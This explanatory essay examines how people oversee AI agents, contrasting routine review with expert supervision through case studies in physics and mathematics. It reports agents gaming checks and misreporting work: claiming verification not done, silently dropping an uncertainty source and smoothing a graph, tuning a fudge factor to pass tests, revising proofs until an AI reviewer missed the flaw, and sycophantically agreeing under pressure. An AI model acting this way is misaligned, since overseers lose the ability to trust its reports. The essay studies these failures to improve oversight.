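The workload is also growing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August, the agents employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research. The comparison assumes that employees work 40 hours a week, and an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, so these ratios show how much work there is to supervise, not how valuable it is.

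### Giving the review to another AI

When Anthropic looked back at past incidents, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That would be a real improvement, since all of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, but two thirds would still have got through. The finding also doesn't account for false alarms. If an automated reviewer raises 50 of them for every real bug, developers may stop reading its comments and miss the real bugs.

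Automated review can also create work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of open-source projects reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. Someone has to check whether the AI's comments are right, and in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they do.

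An AI reviewer with the manager's checklist would have passed the sales report, as she did. It could do better if she also asked it which breakdowns the agent hadn't tried, but that would go beyond routine review.

### Why reviewers stop finding errors

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on industrial plants and aircraft, explains why people are badly suited to checking a machine that is usually right. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The skills needed to take over also fade, because the operator rarely uses them.

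Vigilance decline is the loss of attention over a long watch. Automation bias is a different problem, in which people follow a system's recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia describes how it can develop. An AI works reliably for months, and the employee gets used to checks that rarely change anything. When the AI fails, the company still expects the employee to step in and holds them responsible.

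A reviewer has little to keep her alert when serious errors are rare. If 1% of reports contain one and she reviews 20 reports a week, she gets a report with a serious error about every five weeks. If she catches half of these errors, she catches one about every ten weeks, and she never hears about most of those she misses.

Recent experiments fit both ideas. Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted dangerous commands as a session went on, which looks like vigilance decline. In experiments by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people often adopted wrong suggestions from an AI even when mistakes cost them money, which looks like automation bias. None of these experiments tested people reviewing a finished report in their own field. A person who has to put her name to the report might be more careful, although the testers' decline shows that care can wear off within a session.

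The reviewers in the study by He and colleagues had too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who has too little. A smaller workload would help them, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who no longer expects to find errors. A company could plant a few known errors in the work she checks, which would give her something to find and show the company how many she misses.

### Where final review is still worth its cost

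Companies still have reason to review finished work, especially when errors have serious consequences and the criteria are clear. Clear criteria make a reviewer unlikely to spoil correct work. If an AI is right 99% of the time, her review reduces errors only if she is over 99 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. That is nearly impossible on a close judgement call but feasible when she checks that the account number on a payment matches the one in the supplier's contract.

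Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments, of which 100 have the wrong account number. A clerk catches 70 of these and wrongly stops 20 of the correct ones, or about 0.2%. She is about 350 times as likely to stop a wrong payment as a correct one. Stopping a correct payment also does less harm than missing a wrong one, because a phone call can fix it, while money sent to the wrong account may be gone for good.

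A rule this clear is also easy to automate. Software can compare the account numbers so that the clerk only has to review the few mismatches, some of which will have an innocent explanation.

There is some evidence that this kind of selection improves results, such as the experiment in which an AI passed on only the images it expected a person to classify better, but those images had correct labels. For code, there is more evidence that developers use AI this way than that doing so improves results. In *Level Up!*, 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

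Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 300 changes, 15 of which contain a serious fault. If she spends two minutes on each and catches 20% of the faults, she finds 3. She could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 60 changes she judges riskiest and catch 60% of the faults among them. If those 60 contain half of all the faults, she finds 4.5. If her selection is no better than random, they contain only a fifth of the faults, and she finds 1.8. In this example, selective review finds more faults than a quick look at everything only if the selected changes contain more than a third of them.

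Without a rule for what to review, reviewers may focus on the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* found that when people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. These contributors are the least likely to know what else a change might break, though they may have submitted easier changes. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that nobody reviews any more.

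The reviewer in the example can check how well her changes are being selected by spending one of her ten hours each week on six changes picked at random from the 240 she would otherwise skip. If half of the faults are among those 240, ten weeks of these samples should contain about two faults, and she should find about one. If she finds five, she is probably spending her other nine hours on the wrong changes.

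## Expert supervision and how it differs from routine review

A reviewer needs a sense of where trouble is likely to pick out the riskiest changes before reading them closely, and she may not be able to write it down as a rule. Expert supervision relies on such tacit knowledge throughout. A few physicists and mathematicians have described in detail how they supervised research agents. A good checklist would have caught many of the errors they found, but some of what they contributed wasn't on any checklist.

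### What experts know but can't say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi argued that they attend to the whole face and rely on its details without focusing on them. A pianist who focuses on her fingers may stumble for the same reason. He thought scientists find good problems in a similar way, by sensing that scattered facts belong together before they can say what connects them.

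Polanyi thought it was possible to share such knowledge. For example, the police could help a witness describe a face by showing her pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. But she still couldn't explain how she matched the pictures to her memory.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise others lack it. In the 1970s, Collins studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and they needed contact with someone who had already built one. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part, as cyclists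 learn how to deal with drivers in their own city.

In work with text and code, the relational and collective kinds of tacit knowledge matter most. The sales manager can tell the agent about the merger as soon as she realises it lacks that information. What a research field accepts as convincing evidence is harder to pass on, because that knowledge is collective and keeps changing. Collins argued that machines couldn't acquire collective knowledge without taking part in social life. He wrote before today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text written by such communities, and experiments will have to establish how much of this knowledge they pick up.

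### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

An expert who can't explain a judgement may be right or merely confident. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Under these conditions, intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings to mind something the expert has learned.

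Some intensive care nurses could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They could learn to do this because infections have early signs, and nurses see many babies and soon find out which ones were ill. A stock trader has no similar signs to learn from, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early 20th-century doctor often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid, but he examined their tongues without washing his hands and was infecting them himself.

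A correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one, so Kahneman and Klein advise evaluating an intuition by looking at the environment and the person's experience of it rather than her confidence. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

Open-ended work often fails to meet these conditions because the feedback is slow. Suppose that projects with a certain warning sign fail 50% of the time and other projects fail 30% of the time. Someone would have to see about 93 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. That would take 37 working days at five results a day, but 37 years at five finished projects a year. People can learn more from a failed project than the fact that it failed,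 but few researchers see enough projects to test their hunches about which ones will work.

Supervision can also hide an expert's mistakes from her. When she stops an agent's approach, she rarely finds out whether it would have worked, so she may become more confident in a bad rule each time she applies it. Wen and colleagues found out that they had misjudged many directions only because they let their agents continue.

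The same person can therefore deserve trust on one question and not on another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A physicist has checked thousands of equations and usually found out quickly whether they were right. She has chosen far fewer research directions and may have waited years to learn how each turned out.

### Steering a physics calculation

In *Vibe physics* (2026), Harvard professor Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 for two weeks through a calculation in particle physics. Anthropic published his account as a guest post. The calculation was meant to predict the shape of the spray of particles from a collision at a point where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem that was suited to a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself. He gave Claude only text instructions and edited no files,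 though he also passed on calculations by other AI models.

Claude had written a 20-page draft by the end of the third day. It looked professional, and Schwartz found the errors only when he read it closely.

| What Schwartz noticed | When | What he told Claude | Could a checklist have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude had done only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage | When it announced that it was ready for the second | That it had skipped half the tasks | Yes, by counting them |
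| One term in a formula seemed wrong | While reading the first draft | To account for the term | Perhaps, if it required a derivation of every term |
| The central formula was wrong | While reviewing a revised draft | Which part was wrong, and to derive it again from first principles | Only if it asked whether each formula fitted this particular problem |
| Claude didn't know how to test its results | While checking the calculations | Which standard tests to run, one at a time | Yes, since the tests are standard in the field |

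Correcting the central formula is the clearest example of what Schwartz's expertise added. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything later in the paper depended on it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He took hours to confirm what was wrong, but Claude then fixed it with a two-sentence instruction from him.

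Schwartz's most alarming discovery needed less expertise. He had asked for a graph showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. He became suspicious because the graph looked too good, but anyone who compared the code with his instructions could have found the missing source. The graph alone wouldn't have helped much, because the corrected version looked similar.

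Schwartz estimates that Claude sped up his research tenfold and that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, though the second figure is a guess because he never did the project that way. He also asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, without supervision, and they all failed. But the supervised attempt also had a plan of 102 tasks, over 110 drafts and repeated checks by other models, so some of the improvement probably came from this extra work and didn't depend on his knowledge of physics.

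Supervision also brought a new risk. When Schwartz pressed Claude hard, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. An expert who is wrong may then take Claude's agreement as confirmation.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

Another physicist kept a more systematic record in *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026). Nguyen supervised Claude Code for 57 sessions over 12 working days while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could compare its results with those of an established program. Of the 15 problems Nguyen logged, the agent solved ten by itself, he helped it solve two faster, and three needed his judgement.

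Those proportions seem to fit the small gap between intermediate and expert users of Claude Code, since good tests dealt with most of the problems. But a count of problems doesn't show how much time each one took. The agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions (58%) adjusting numbers in a design that could never have worked.

The difficulty was an effect that blurs a pattern in the distribution of galaxies. The agent's design assumed that this blurring was the same in every direction. It is in fact stronger along the line of sight, because the galaxies' own motion affects their apparent distance. If $\Sigma^2$ measures the strength of the blurring and $f$ the rate at which cosmic structure grows, the formula that Nguyen gives implies

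$$\frac{\Sigma^2_{\text{along the line of sight}}}{\Sigma^2_{\text{across it}}} = (1+f)^2.$$

If $f$ is 0.7, the blurring measure is almost three times as large along the line of sight as across it. The agent therefore kept improving one result at the expense of another, and its errors ranged from 8% to 86%.

Nguyen told the agent that its design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, without mentioning any physics. The agent defended the design and kept adjusting numbers. When he later explained that the blurring depends on direction, the agent rebuilt the program in one session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%. The agent had already found the relevant part of the established program in its first sessions, but hadn't connected it with the failing tests.

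This is good evidence that the content of a redirection matters, although it comes from one agent on one problem. Nguyen didn't test whether just pointing to the right part of the older program would have worked as well. His expertise didn't produce an instant answer, since he supervised throughout the 33 sessions. A checklist item such as "stop after five sessions without progress" could have led someone to notice the problem much earlier, but somebody would still have had to know what to change.

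Two results remained slightly off after the redesign. The agent tried different values for an extra number in the formula and found that 0.27 brought every result within 1% of the established program's. All the tests passed. Nguyen asked what 0.27 represented in the theory. It had no theoretical meaning and only compensated for an error under the test conditions, and it would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. Three lines of code with the correct formula made the number unnecessary.

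The project's written rules had banned fudge factors from the start. The agent didn't recognise 0.27 as one because it appeared inside an existing physics formula, where some adjustable numbers are legitimate. Applying the rule required knowing which numbers have a physical meaning. A test under several conditions could have exposed the problem without that knowledge, as long as the agent didn't also tune the number to pass the test.

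Nguyen concludes that the program became trustworthy more because of how he organised supervision than because of the model's ability. One project can't show that, because a more capable model might have found the right design in the first week, and the same supervision might have failed with a weaker one.

### A proof worth rescuing

Experts also notice when rejected work is worth keeping. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a mathematical problem to other agents, while the user can follow and redirect them. One early user, Marc Lackenby, asked about an open problem on finite groups. Mathematicians can define a group by a list of rules that its elements obey. The question was whether every finite group has a finite list in which removing any one rule makes the group infinite.

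The system set one group of agents to prove the claim and another to disprove it. The first draft contained a proof, but an AI reviewer had found a gap in it and marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read the draft anyway and thought the strategy was very clever. The reviewer's objection made him realise he knew how to fill the gap. He explained how, and the system wrote a complete proof. Lackenby then extended the result, added examples and asked for a final review, which found two minor errors.

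A routine check had already found the gap in the proof, and a reviewer who could only accept or reject it would have stopped there. Lackenby saw the value of the failed attempt and supplied the missing step. He thinks the system works best when the user knows the field.

Two other mathematicians contributed more at the start. Gergely Bérczi wrote an introduction to his problem that included known methods and hints from his earlier experiments with another AI system. The agents produced proofs of two conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper appeared. Semon Rezchikov supplied relevant papers and agreed on an exact statement of his problem before the agents began. They proved a key step, and the proof passed careful checking. They also helped him find out quickly that another idea didn't work, instead of spending a week on it.

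Zheng and colleagues picked these cases from a small group of early users, and they acknowledge that others found the system less useful. Nobody tested whether the agents would have filled the gap that Lackenby filled if they had been given more time. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since May 2026, so a newer one might have managed that step without him, though it might still have needed someone to decide that the result was worth extending.

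### Knowing which fault is fatal

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The experts were the papers' original authors, who wrote the questions and graded the agents' finished papers as they would for a leading conference, but didn't steer the agents in between.

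The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper claiming that a model's internal signals couldn't improve the detector. One author called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

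AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the authors later raised, including a general claim based on six failed attempts. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again.

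A checklist can therefore reveal a fatal flaw without showing that it is fatal. The authors knew which faults could be fixed by editing and which made the whole study worthless. Their judgement looks like Collins's collective tacit knowledge, because it depends on what a research community would accept. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which a simple automated check could have caught.

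More time didn't solve the problem. After the agents submitted drafts that they themselves rated as weak, Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by 24 hours. The agents ran more experiments, but the authors still rejected the results. In another trial on the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes.

An expert who had checked in after five hours might have told the personality agent to test its other ideas before choosing one. Nobody tried this, so the experiment can't show whether it would have rescued the paper. The researchers who ran the study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. Several of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. Still, the AI reviewers made similar criticisms, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

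### The two kinds of oversight compared

These projects make it easier to say how expert supervision differs from routine review in practice:

| | Routine review | Expert supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts attention | The next item on a list | Something that looks wrong, suspiciously good or unexpectedly promising |
| Standard applied | Criteria written in advance | Partly unwritten knowledge of what makes a result sound or important |
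| Timing | At the end or at fixed checkpoints | Whenever a change of direction could still help |
| What the agent receives | Approval, rejection or a list of faults | A missing idea, a pointed question or a new direction |
| Typical failure | Missing whatever the list leaves out | Acting on a confident but mistaken hunch, which the agent may adopt |
| How far it scales | Far, because software can do much of it | Only as far as the time and experience of a few people allow |

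A person can switch between routine review and expert supervision within minutes. Schwartz was doing routine review when he counted the missing tasks and expert supervision when he questioned the central formula. He now typically runs four or five projects at once, checking results and sending new instructions for each. That is far more than he could do by hand, but software could check a far larger number of calculations against a list. An expert who runs many projects at once may have time only for the routine checks.

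### How well the distinction holds up

Experts supplied most of these accounts after they knew how the work had turned out, and people tend to remember the suspicions that proved correct. Suppose an expert questions 40 steps in an agent's work and 8 turn out to be wrong. If she later describes only those 8, her judgement will look almost perfect, although she was right one time in five. Her questions could still be worthwhile, because 32 false alarms at five minutes each take less than three hours. But readers can't work out how much time the false alarms took from a list of her successes.

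Nguyen's log reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because he classified his own interventions. A better test would start many copies of an agent from the same point in a project. Some would receive the expert's advice, some a general request to reconsider, and the rest nothing. Specialists who didn't know what each copy had received would grade the results. If the general request worked as well as the advice, the expert's knowledge would have added little at that point.

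Experts can also put some tacit knowledge into words when asked the right questions. The nurses who could recognise infections could not at first explain how they did it. When researchers asked them about particular babies, they identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. According to Kahneman and Klein, these signs became the basis of a training programme for new nurses. An expert's correction to an agent can likewise become a test or a reusable instruction, as it did in VibeTrace, so work that needs expert supervision now may soon need only routine review.

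Written instructions don't always convey an expert's knowledge, though. Schwartz gave Claude standing instructions never to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes" and to admit when it didn't know something. He found that these helped a little, but not enough. Tests are harder to satisfy with words alone, but Zheng and colleagues occasionally saw agents revise a flawed argument until the AI reviewer could no longer find the flaw, which also made it harder for people to find.

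When similar cases recur, a formula may even apply an expert's knowledge better than she does. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The researcher built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because the models applied the same weights every time. This is a strong argument for automating expert judgements that often recur in the same form. The argument is weaker for a problem like Nguyen's, which he had to recognise without a series of earlier examples.

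Experts' intuitions, formed on human work, may also mislead them about AI work. Zheng and colleagues found that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with careful reasoning, but language models can typeset a bad proof perfectly. Suppose half of all drafts, human or AI, are sound, and 90% of sound human drafts look polished but only 30% of flawed ones do. A polished human draft then has a 75% chance of being sound. If every AI draft looks polished, a polished one has only a 50% chance, and an expert who relies on polish will trust too many of them.

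Experts can learn new cues, and agents work fast enough to give them a lot of practice. Users of Google DeepMind's system learned to recognise when its agents were stuck in a cycle of revision and rejection, and trusted the output less. Schwartz learned that Claude often said it had verified something when it hadn't. But the models keep changing. Schwartz estimated that they went from the level of a first-year graduate student to that of a second-year student between August and December 2025. An expert who needs 37 working days to learn one warning sign may have little time to use it before a new model makes different mistakes.
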